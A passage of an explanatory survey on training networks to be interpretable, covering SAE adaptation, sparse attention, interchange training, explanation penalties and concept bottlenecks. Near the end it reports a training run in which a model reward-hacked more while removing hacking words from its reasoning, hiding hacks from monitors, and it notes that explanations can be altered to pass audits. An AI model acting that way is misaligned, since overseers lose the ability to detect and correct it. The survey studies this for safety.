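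Adaptation also made it more practical to insert several SAEs at once, which researchers need to do to trace how features in different layers affect each other. With three SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, below the unadapted model's loss with one SAE. With seven, it lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

To check general capability, Chen and colleagues ran the models with and without the SAE. These are the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points:

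| Network | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.3 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Original with SAE | 44.2 | 64.2 | 70.9 |
| Adapted with SAE | 45.8 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| Adapted, SAE removed | 50.0 | 68.8 | 72.7 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that adaptation does not harm general capability is broadly right for the adapted model without its SAE, although the 9-billion-weight model lost 1.2 points. But adaptation recovered only about a quarter to a third of the points lost by inserting the SAE, so most of that loss remains when the model runs with its explanation in place.

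### Tuning the autoencoder instead

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, left the model alone and changed the last stage of the SAE's training. For the final 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run, the SAE minimises

½ (‖h − ĥ‖² + α KL(ŷ, y))

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, and the second measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. Karvonen resets α for every batch so that the two terms have equal weight.

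This short stage cut the substitution loss gap by 20–50%. In a direct comparison on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, it did slightly better than LoRA corrections applied throughout the model and much better than corrections applied only after the SAE. It worked less well with very sparse SAEs. With 20 active features, training had not converged, and an SAE trained on the model's predictions from the start had a lower loss.

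Karvonen found that combining methods closed little more of the gap, which suggests that the two approaches fix many of the same errors. The fix also seems to be simple. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half the benefit of tuning it fully, and a small linear layer placed after the SAE gave about 60%. Chen and colleagues had found a similar pattern when correcting the model instead of the SAE. Correcting only the next layer gave 88% of the improvement from correcting all the later layers.

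Suppose an SAE returns every activation 10% too small and the next layer multiplies its input by 1. An activation of 10 then produces an output of 9 instead of 10. Multiplying the SAE's output by 1.11 fixes this, and so does raising the next layer's weight to 1.11, so after either change the other is unnecessary. The real error is probably less uniform, but it behaves in much the same way.

Ordinary SAE training could easily leave such an error uncorrected, because squared reconstruction error weights all directions in activation space equally, while the model's predictions depend on some directions far more than others. A short period of training on the predictions penalizes errors according to how much they affect those predictions.

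This part of the gap was therefore a fault in the explanation that a small adjustment could correct, not evidence that the network computes something the dictionary cannot express. At least 45% of the gap remained in the Gemma Scope experiments and at least half in Karvonen's. Some of that may come from information the SAE discards, which later layers cannot recover unless they can infer it from the remaining features. More training might also reduce the gap, since Chen and colleagues' corrections had not finished converging. But if the only aim is to reduce the substitution loss gap, Karvonen's results leave little reason to change the model.

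Reducing the gap doesn't reliably make the features more useful, either. The SAEBench tests measure, for example, whether single features detect known concepts and whether editing one attribute of a city leaves its other attributes unchanged. Karvonen's tuning improved both scores for SAEs of the older ReLU design, but made those SAEs worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and some were in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues' adapted model improved on several SAEBench tests, but the accuracy of the feature descriptions barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.830.

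Karvonen also compared SAEs trained on the model's predictions from the start. They reached a similar loss but did notably worse on several of the tests. Two dictionaries can evidently preserve a model's predictions about equally well yet contain different features, so the loss gap is a poor way to choose between them.

### Adapting the model to a more convenient dictionary

A better reason to change the model is to give its features a property they lack. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) wanted to edit one feature without disturbing the others. Overlapping features make this difficult. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, raising one feature by 10 also raises the reading along the other by 3.

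Miller and colleagues retrained an SAE with a penalty on such overlaps. They then froze its feature directions and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B around them on mathematical word problems. In 3,960 test cases, they replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

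Both models in this comparison had been adapted, so the improvement comes from the penalty rather than the adaptation. The test is fairly lenient, because a character's name has no effect on the answer to a sum. Miller and colleagues found that each feature they examined kept its meaning at every penalty strength, which suggests that training did not repurpose the features.

### Making attention sparse after training

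An SAE describes what a layer contains, but researchers also want to know how information moves between layers and between words. Language models move information between token positions with *attention heads*. Each head compares a query vector qᵢ at one position with a key vector kⱼ at another, and the result determines how much information the head copies. Ordinary attention gives some weight to every position a head can attend to, so even a simple task may involve many connections.

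Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to each connection, which opens with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ) and otherwise blocks the connection completely. They then continue training the model to solve

minimise: expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

where τ is a limit that the researchers choose. While the loss is below the limit, training puts more pressure on the gates to close. When the loss goes above it, the pressure eases and the model can recover.

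They applied this to GPT-2 (124 million weights) and OLMo-7B (7 billion). Only 0.22% of connections stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. GPT-2's loss started at 3.48 with a limit of 3.50, and OLMo's started at 2.25 with a limit of 2.29. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits, and OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original loss, which is nearly true. Under the scaling rule used earlier, where loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, OLMo's increase corresponds to training with about 70% of the original compute.

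The circuits became much smaller. To find them, the researchers ranked a model's attention heads by importance and kept adding heads until they accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer. On a letter-copying task, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

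Fine-tuning does more than remove the unimportant parts of the old circuits. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, only about 40–50% were the same. This overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many heads they compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random selections of 9 would share about 6% on average, but two random selections of 61 would share about 42%. Individual connections overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

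Draye and colleagues say this reorganisation is intended. They argue that the original model spreads simple behaviours over more parts than necessary, and they use the extra training to find a simpler arrangement that performs as well. That makes sense if the goal is a readable model. But the 9-head circuit shows that GPT-2 *could* copy letters this way, and much less about how the original GPT-2 does it.

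*Circuit Condensation* (2026) concentrates one behaviour at a time into a smaller circuit. It accepts a cut to the circuit only if the model keeps both that behaviour and its general language performance on held-out data. The resulting circuits are small enough to test every subset of their parts, which is usually impossible for circuits taken from an unmodified model.

### Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm

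*Interchange intervention training*, which predates sparse training, specifies the algorithm that the network should implement, whereas sparse training only makes the circuit small. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Wu and colleagues start with a causal model C, a small program whose variables have known meanings. They assign each variable V to a group of neurons Π(V), then train the network N so that those neurons behave like the variable.

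The training uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. The network processes both, and the researchers replace the activations of Π(V) in the base run with those from the source run. They make the same swap in the program, whose output becomes the correct answer for the network:

minimise over N: sum over b, s of Loss(C(b, with V from s), N(b, with Π(V) from s))

If this loss reaches zero, the program correctly predicts the result of every such swap. The share of swaps where the two outputs agree, which Geiger and colleagues call the *interchange intervention accuracy*, directly measures causal faithfulness.

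Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only when two inputs are both 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The causal model says that h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. Now take (1, 1) as the base and replace h₂ with its value from the source (0, 1). The second input is 1 in both cases, so the program still answers "true". But h₂ falls from 0.55 to 0.5, the sum is exactly 1, and the network answers "false". The two disagree on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, which gives an interchange accuracy of 81.25%.

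One training update raises the causal score to 100%, although h₁ still contains 0.05x₂. The network now has enough margin that this leakage no longer affects its answers. As with the mislabelled slot in the first example, a perfect causal score doesn't rule out leakage.

The method can also improve performance. In one task, a network saw four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three it should report. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test data included those combinations. An ordinary network scored 0% on the test. Interchange training raised the score to 93.9% and the interchange accuracy from 20.6% to 94.9%.

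Much of this gain probably came from information supplied by the causal model. The training swapped activations between positions, which exposed the later layers to the missing combinations along with the correct answers. Without swaps between positions, the test score was 0.09%. Training that swapped parts of the images instead, with no intervention inside the network, also reached 90.9%. The method also requires knowing a suitable algorithm in advance, and nobody knows one for most of what a language model can do.

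Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that this training never intervenes on neurons outside the assigned groups, so those neurons can still take part in the computation. For example, two such neurons might add x and −x to the output. They cancel out in every training swap, so the program passes all its tests, but changing either one alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues add a loss that penalises any change in the output caused by swapping an unassigned part. In their experiments, the original method left some unassigned parts with large effects, and the stricter version largely removed those effects. But the new loss constrains those parts only on inputs like the ones used in training.

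Gupta and colleagues used the stricter method to build 86 small transformers with known circuits, as a benchmark for tools that search for circuits. Because the explanations are true by construction, researchers can check a tool's answer against the correct one.

### Which network does the explanation describe?

After any of this training, the explanation applies to the fine-tuned network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, which is partly why Karvonen prefers to tune the SAE.

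Whether the SAE stays in place also matters. In the earlier example, the next layer's weight rose to 1.11 to compensate for an SAE that returned 9 instead of 10. The output is now about 10 with the SAE, matching the original model, but 11.1 without it. Inserting the SAE still lowers the output by about 10%, as it did before fine-tuning, so the SAE describes the adapted network no better than it described the original.

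The MMLU scores suggest that something like this happens in practice. Inserting the SAE lowered the score of the original Gemma-2-2B by 5.1 points and that of the adapted version by 4.2. For the 27-billion-weight model, the drop was 1.2 points before adaptation and 1.4 after. The drop shrank substantially only for the 9-billion-weight model, from 5.8 points to 3.1. A single benchmark is a crude measure, but comparing scores with and without the SAE is relevant for anyone who plans to use the adapted model without it. *Resa* (2025) describes a method for training reasoning models that adapts a model around a frozen SAE and then removes the SAE before the model is used. The SAE's account of that model needs to be tested again after the removal.

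A company that deploys the adapted network with the SAE still inside avoids the problem, because all the information passing through that layer goes through the features. But it has to accept the loss of capability. If the company keeps using the original network instead, an explanation of the adapted network is useful only if the two networks work in the same way.

Similar outputs are weak evidence that a program describes how a network works. Geiger and colleagues trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on extra examples answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy, which measures how well the program describes the model. Models given interchange training were nearly perfect on both the task and interchange accuracy.

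Chen and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. After adaptation, activations in the layers following the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than with the SAE alone. This suggests that the corrections mostly repaired the original computation rather than creating a new way to produce the same output. But this result is an average, which could hide differences on the rare inputs an auditor may care about most.

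A more direct test is to make the same intervention in both networks and compare the results. This is straightforward when all the corrections come after the SAE, because the activations at that layer are unchanged and a feature's direction means the same thing in both networks. It is harder after sparse attention training, where most of the important connections have moved. One possible solution is to use *bridges*, which are linear maps that translate between two networks' activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains them alongside a sparse model to connect it to an existing dense one.

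The same caution applies even to small changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, used fine-tuning to remove layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the analysis of transformers. The loss of GPT-2 XL rose by only 0.03. They present the fine-tuned models as analogues of the GPT-2 models for interpretability research. This is sensible, because a circuit found in an analogue is a good hypothesis about GPT-2 that researchers can test by intervening on GPT-2 itself.

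## Penalising a network for giving the wrong explanation

Sparse attention training and SAE adaptation are meant to preserve a network's behaviour while making it easier to describe. But an explanation can also reveal that the behaviour is wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives the example of a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of readmission. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care, so they were readmitted less often. More data from the same hospital would not correct this. Ross and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss whenever the network's explanation includes something the network should ignore.

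### Marking inputs as irrelevant

The explanation they penalise is the input gradient. Someone first marks the inputs that should not matter, setting Aₙd to 1 if input d is irrelevant to example n and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where pₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for example n, and the θᵢ are its weights. The middle term grows when a small change to a marked input would change the log probabilities. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. The loss pushes the marked gradients down but doesn't push the others up, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant input should be.

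Without the logarithm, the penalty would have almost no effect on most examples once the network had become confident. Suppose there are two classes, and raising a marked input by 1 raises the log-odds of the first class by w. The gradient of that class's probability p is then p(1 − p)w, while the quantity in the penalty is (1 − 2p)w. If w is 2 and the network is 99.9% confident in the first class, the gradient of p is only 0.002, but the quantity in the penalty is about −2. However, the logarithmic version is zero at p = 0.5, however large w is.

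Ross and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. Their network had two hidden layers and scored 98% in training and 96% on the test images. They then added a 4-by-4 grey square to a random corner of every image. In the training images the square's shade was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 3 had a square of shade 180 and a 7 had one of shade 80. In the test images the shade was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. In one test image, the network classified a 7 as a 3 because of its square. A network that used only the square would have scored about 10% on the test images, so this one was evidently using both the square and the digit.

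With the squares marked as irrelevant and λ₁ set to 1,000, test accuracy returned to the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) later repeated the test with a convolutional network, and the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%.

A simpler version shows where the gain comes from. Let y have mean zero and variance 1. The network takes a shape reading s, which is y plus noise of variance 0.25, and a square c, which equals y in training. It outputs u·s + v·c, so its gradient with respect to c is v and the penalty is λv². In the test data, c still has variance 1 but is independent of y.

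| λ | Weight on shape | Weight on square | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The penalty makes the network perform worse on data with the same false clue as the training set, but ten times better on data without it. This makes the penalty's weight, λ₁, hard to choose. The usual method is to pick the value that does best on held-out data, but if that data has the same false clue, the best value would be zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction error and the penalty are of similar size. If it goes much higher, the network stops learning the task.

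Their best evidence that the penalty changes what a network uses comes from a different dataset. They joined measurements of iris flowers to breast-cancer records, so that either set of columns could predict the class. An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy on test records, but 81% when the flower measurements were removed. Networks penalised for using the flower measurements scored almost the same with and without them. Removing an input is an intervention, so this result doesn't depend on gradients accurately showing which inputs a network uses.

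Marking inputs takes work, but a network may need only a few marked examples. In a test with tiny coloured images, either of two rules gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. Marking that rule's pixels in 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, was enough to make it learn the other rule, as long as every training batch included marked examples.

Ross and colleagues also offer a procedure for people who don't know which inputs to mark. They train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, train a second network that avoids them, and repeat until accuracy falls. This explores the Rashomon set, the many models that predict about equally well. An expert then picks the model with the most sensible reasons. On the images with grey squares, the second network already recovered the normal accuracy. By the last round, some networks had started to use the squares again.

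### Patches on skin-cancer images

A gradient treats each pixel separately, which is awkward when the false clue is an object. Rieger and colleagues penalise a different explanation, called *contextual decomposition*. It takes a chosen group of inputs S and splits the network's output scores, layer by layer, into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

Here β is the contribution of the group and γ is everything else. The penalty is the absolute difference between β and a target value, and the target is zero for a group that should not matter. Because β comes from an ordinary forward pass, training doesn't have to differentiate a gradient, which takes a lot of computation.

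Rieger and colleagues applied it to 21,654 skin images. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch beside the lesion and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer. They found the patches automatically by colour and penalised any contribution from them to the network's prediction. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.

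| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images removed from training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The improvement over ordinary training is small, and simply discarding the patched images achieves half of it. The gradient penalty did badly, but the comparison is probably unfair because Rieger and colleagues had to run it with small batches and couldn't search more widely for good settings, due to memory limits.

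The scores also don't show whether the penalised network stopped using the patches. Since only benign images have them, the AUC on all images is roughly the average of the AUCs for patched and unpatched benign images. By that estimate, the penalised network scores about 0.99 on the patched ones. The network trained without patched images scores about 0.98 on them, so those lesions may be easy to classify for other reasons. Heatmaps from a second explanation method did assign the patches less importance in the penalised network. Pasting a patch onto a malignant image would be a more direct test.

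The same penalty can also make a network rely more on an input. Using the COMPAS data on reoffending, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to give race and its interactions greater importance. The share of people who did not reoffend but for whom the network recommended jail fell from 47% to 39% among black defendants and from 22% to 20% among white defendants, while accuracy stayed about the same. Hiding race from the network had lowered the rate for black defendants only to 44%, because other inputs, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Few people would have guessed that this was the right explanation to ask for, and Rieger and colleagues warn that a wrong target produces a wrong model, just as wrong labels do.

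### Asking for a better explanation without choosing its content

Other methods penalise a network when its explanations are inaccurate or noisy, without specifying which inputs it should use. ExpO, by Plumb and colleagues, penalises the error of a linear function fitted around each training example. In tests on seven regression datasets, the error of LIME's explanations often fell by more than half, and the smallest improvements were around 25%. Prediction error fell on three of the datasets and stayed similar on the others. A preference for smooth functions often helps when data are scarce, and six of the datasets had fewer than 2,000 examples. But prediction error also fell on the seventh, which had about 515,000.

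In a dataset of house prices, the error of the linear explanation around one house fell from 1.15 to 0.02. Four of the explanation's eleven coefficients went to zero, and another went from −0.3 to −0.5. The explanation became simpler and more accurate because the network now computed a different function, which predicted prices about as well as the original.

Plumb and colleagues then checked whether people could use the explanations. Participants saw a house and had to raise the network's predicted price to a target by changing one input at a time, with a new explanation after each change. The 54 participants kept in the analysis needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which network's explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. These results are stronger evidence than the fidelity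 score, which training optimised directly. Some who preferred the ordinary network said it made the target easier to hit. Plumb and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable jumps in its predicted price sometimes hit the target by luck.

*Saliency guided training* aims at cleaner gradients. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, find the inputs with the smallest gradients at each step and replace them, in images, with random values. If x̃ is the altered input, training minimises

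prediction error + λ · KL(f(x), f(x̃))

so the network learns to give the same answer when the inputs that its gradients rank lowest are scrambled. The resulting maps highlighted the object more and the background less, and Ismail and colleagues report that accuracy did not suffer. The cost was in computation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training took about 124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each, compared with 118 passes at 24 seconds, or 3.3 times as long in total. It also needed twice the memory.

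Ismail and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from MNIST images and measuring the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell faster after saliency guided training, which they take as a sign of better explanations. But a network that had come to depend on fewer pixels would also fail sooner when it lost them, even if the ranking were no more accurate than before.

Training can also penalise the difference between two explanation methods' scores to make the methods agree. Suppose one method multiplies the gradient by the input and the other sets the input to zero and measures the change in output. For the function x² at x = 2, the first gives 8 and the second gives 4. For a linear function wx at the same point, both give 2w. Training can therefore reduce the disagreement by making the network more linear, which reduces accuracy wherever the task requires a nonlinear function.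 Agreement is also weak evidence that the scores are right, because methods based on the same gradients can be wrong in the same way.

### Lowering the penalty while keeping the feature

All these penalties act on a measurement of the network. Researchers hope that the easiest way to improve the measurement during training is for the network to stop using the unwanted feature, but the loss doesn't require that.

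The grey squares, for example, come in only ten shades in training, 25 apart. A network could respond to them through a staircase function that is flat near each shade and jumps in between. It would identify the digit from the square perfectly, yet its gradient with respect to the square would be zero on every training image, for the same reason that the loan model's gradient was zero at an income of 49. The penalty would then be zero too, and a gradient map would show no reliance on the square. In the experiment of Ross and colleagues, the recovery in test accuracy rules out the staircase, because a network still relying on the squares could not have achieved it.

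Saliency guided training would penalise the staircase. The square would have the smallest gradient, so the procedure would scramble it, which would change the output and raise the second term of the loss. The network could lower its loss by ignoring the square, or by having a gradient that reflects its use of the square. A penalty that includes an intervention is harder to satisfy with a misleading gradient, at least for the interventions carried out during training.

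Another test by Rieger and colleagues shows two ways a penalty can fail. They gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test, so a network that followed colour would be wrong almost every time. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, where guessing would score 10%. The gradient penalty left the score at 0.2%, so the network was still following colour. The penalty may have been satisfied without changing this, or it may have been too weak to matter, and the score can't be used to tell which. A third method, which penalises gradients averaged over many inputs, reached 10.0%, but only by making the network give the same answer to every image, which avoids relying on colour by ignoring the input altogether. Contextual decomposition did best, with 31.0%, by penalising reliance on single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This is real progress, but the network still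 misread more than two-thirds of the digits.

Failures like these can also be deliberate. Researchers have altered what a network's explanations show while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that ExpO does not protect local explanations against such manipulation, or stop them from leading people to trust a model too much. An organisation that must pass an audit based on one published explanation method therefore has a reason to improve the explanation without changing the decisions.

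### Training on written reasoning

The clearest recent case is from Google, which wanted to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Google looked for *reward hacks*, ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

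During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring the model by counting these words would have thought it was hacking less. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model's vocabulary therefore changed much more than how often it disclosed its hacks. A careful reader could still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end, but would have missed roughly four times as many as at the start.

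In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the text probably caused the decline. The comparison doesn't show that this pressure caused the extra hacking, which may have come from the rest of the training. The effect may also be larger in Google's models than in others. Cheng notes that Gemini models, even the weaker ones, are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

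The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already proposed a general rule against this kind of training, and Long discusses the rule in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*. It says that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the technique they use to inspect it, because the model will learn to defeat the technique and they will no longer be able to tell when it misbehaves. Google's result supports the rule for written reasoning.

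The rule against training on an inspection technique is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. Ross and colleagues trained on the technique they used for inspection, and their network did stop following the grey squares. It could use the shape of the digit instead, which is almost as reliable, so giving up the square reduced training accuracy only slightly. In Google's run, a hack that the reasoning didn't mention could presumably still earn its reward, so it was probably easier to change the words than the behaviour. But the rule is right that this kind of training makes the explanation less useful as evidence. Once training has pushed a gradient to zero, a zero gradient no longer shows that the network ignores the input, so Ross and colleagues had to rely on test accuracy instead.

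Written reasoning is also unusually easy to change, because it is part of the model's output and a model can often reach the same answer after writing something different. An input gradient is computed from the network itself and is always the correct local slope. The staircase network does have a slope of zero at those images, and the mistake is to treat the slope as a measure of what the network uses. Training can change a gradient only by changing the function, and it can hide information from a probe or an SAE only by changing activations that later layers may need. That probably makes evasion harder, but we can't infer how much harder from the 36.4% figure, because it comes from a run that put the pressure on text.

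## Routing a classifier's predictions through named concepts

Penalising a wrong explanation discourages a network from using certain inputs but doesn't specify what it should use instead. A *concept bottleneck model* specifies this in advance by first predicting concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then predicting the label from those concepts alone. A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can change it and see how that affects the label. The idea is older than modern neural networks, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed how to build such a bottleneck into almost any of them.

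### From input to concepts to label

The method needs training examples that come with both a label y and a set of concept values c. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of the network so that it has one neuron per concept. The part before that layer is the concept predictor g, the part after it is the label predictor f, and the whole network computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

There are two losses. The concept loss L_C compares g(x) with the true concepts, and the label loss L_Y compares the final prediction with the true label. *Independent training* fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept values, so f meets g's mistakes only when the model is in use. *Sequential training* fits g, freezes it, and then fits f to g's predictions. *Joint training* fits both together:

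minimise over f, g: L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)

Only joint training lets the label loss change the concepts. As λ approaches zero, it turns into ordinary training.

Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds from the CUB dataset. For the X-rays, the network predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 through ten concepts that radiologists use. For the photographs, it classified the birds into 200 species through 112 visible attributes.

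| Training | X-rays: typical error in grade (RMSE) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, where sequential training needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but the bottlenecks got only 3.1–3.4% of the concepts wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network. Training a network to represent the concepts therefore worked better here than looking for them afterwards.

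The bottleneck also gave some protection against false clues. In one test, each bird species appeared against its own type of background in the training images and a different type in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it.

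To correct a concept in the X-ray model, a user replaces the predicted value with the right one and runs f again. In the bird model, f takes log-odds rather than probabilities, and no log-odds value corresponds exactly to "true". Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of the concept's training values for "true" and the 5th for "false". They simulated the user by taking corrections from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were correct, because its label predictor had trained on true concept values.

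The way the birds were labelled makes the results look better than they should. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority labels for its species. A photograph that hides the belly is therefore still labelled with a belly colour, and the surest way for a network to predict that colour is to recognise the species first. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the shared labels make the intervention results optimistic, although they corrected an attribute only where it was visible.

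### Spare precision in a concept score

The true value of "has fur" is 0 or 1, but a *soft* bottleneck passes on a score such as 0.98, and the later digits can hold other information. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier that separates cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values can't distinguish them. But the concept predictor can score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can learn to compare the two scores.

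This lowers the training loss. If the two scores are 0.99 and 0.98 instead of both being 0.99, the concept loss rises by about 0.01, while telling cats from dogs lowers the label loss by up to 0.69. The concept loss would need nearly 70 times the weight of the label loss to stop that leak from lowering the total loss, and the network could then use a smaller difference.

The same trade-off appears in the earlier example, where the target is 3a + b and the only slot has the label "a". Let the slot hold z = a + kb and keep the output at 3z. The task error is (1 − 3k)² and the squared error of the concept is k². If the concept error has weight w, training minimises

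(1 − 3k)² + wk²

The derivative, −6(1 − 3k) + 2wk, is zero at

k = 3/(9 + w)

| Concept weight w | Leak k | Task error | Correlation of the slot with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.958 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.986 |
| 91 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.9996 |

At w = 9, the leak has halved from 1/3 to 1/6, but the task error is already 0.25. The leak approaches 0 only as w grows without limit, and the network's output then approaches 3a, with an error approaching 1.

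Even this makes the penalty look stronger than it is, because there is only one slot and its output weight can't change. A network with two slots for a could store z₁ = a + kb and z₂ = a − kb, then compute

1.5(z₁ + z₂) + (z₁ − z₂)/(2k) = 3a + b

This is exact for any k above zero. The concept error is 2k², which we can make as small as we like, so no finite w removes the leak. The construction is the fur-and-tail trick with the difference between the slots magnified. In practice, noise and limits on the size of the weights presumably limit how small k can be.

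Leakage can make predictions worse when a user corrects a concept. In the one-slot network with w = 0, the slot holds a + b/3 and every prediction is right. If a user corrects the slot to a, the network outputs 3a and the task error rises from 0 to 1. Koh and colleagues saw a milder effect in the X-ray model. When they gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01, replacing the model's concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

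### Three remedies that failed

Joint training rewards the concept predictor for leaking information about the label, but a concept predictor trained first, without the label, can leak too. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows this in an extreme case. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a dataset that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so they should have given no help with the task, yet the label predictor reached 69% accuracy, where chance is about 50%.

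The score for the concept "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Even among images that are clearly not 4s, those that look more like a 4 score higher. The score therefore gives rough information about how each image compares with the others, which helps with many tasks besides recognising 4s. The concept predictor's training did not involve odd and even numbers, so this leak comes from the soft scores rather than from the label loss.

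Another remedy is to add unlabelled slots, meant to capture information that the named concepts lack. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the label was true if at least two of the facts were. Two of the facts were labelled concepts. A network given their true values scored an AUC of 0.875, the maximum possible from two of the three facts. A jointly trained bottleneck with just those two slots scored 0.999, and each slot predicted the missing fact with an AUC of about 0.75. An added unlabelled slot did not reliably capture the missing fact, and it sometimes contained information about the two labelled ones.

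They also tested *concept whitening*, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated during training, but any of the concepts could still be predicted from any of the representations. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If s is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then s and s² are uncorrelated, although s determines s². Whitening also checks each concept through a single summary number, while the label predictor receives a longer list of numbers that can hold more information.

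Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating leakage as a warning. If soft scores predict the label much better than yes-or-no values, the concept list is probably missing something, and an expert should revise it.

### Passing on only yes or no

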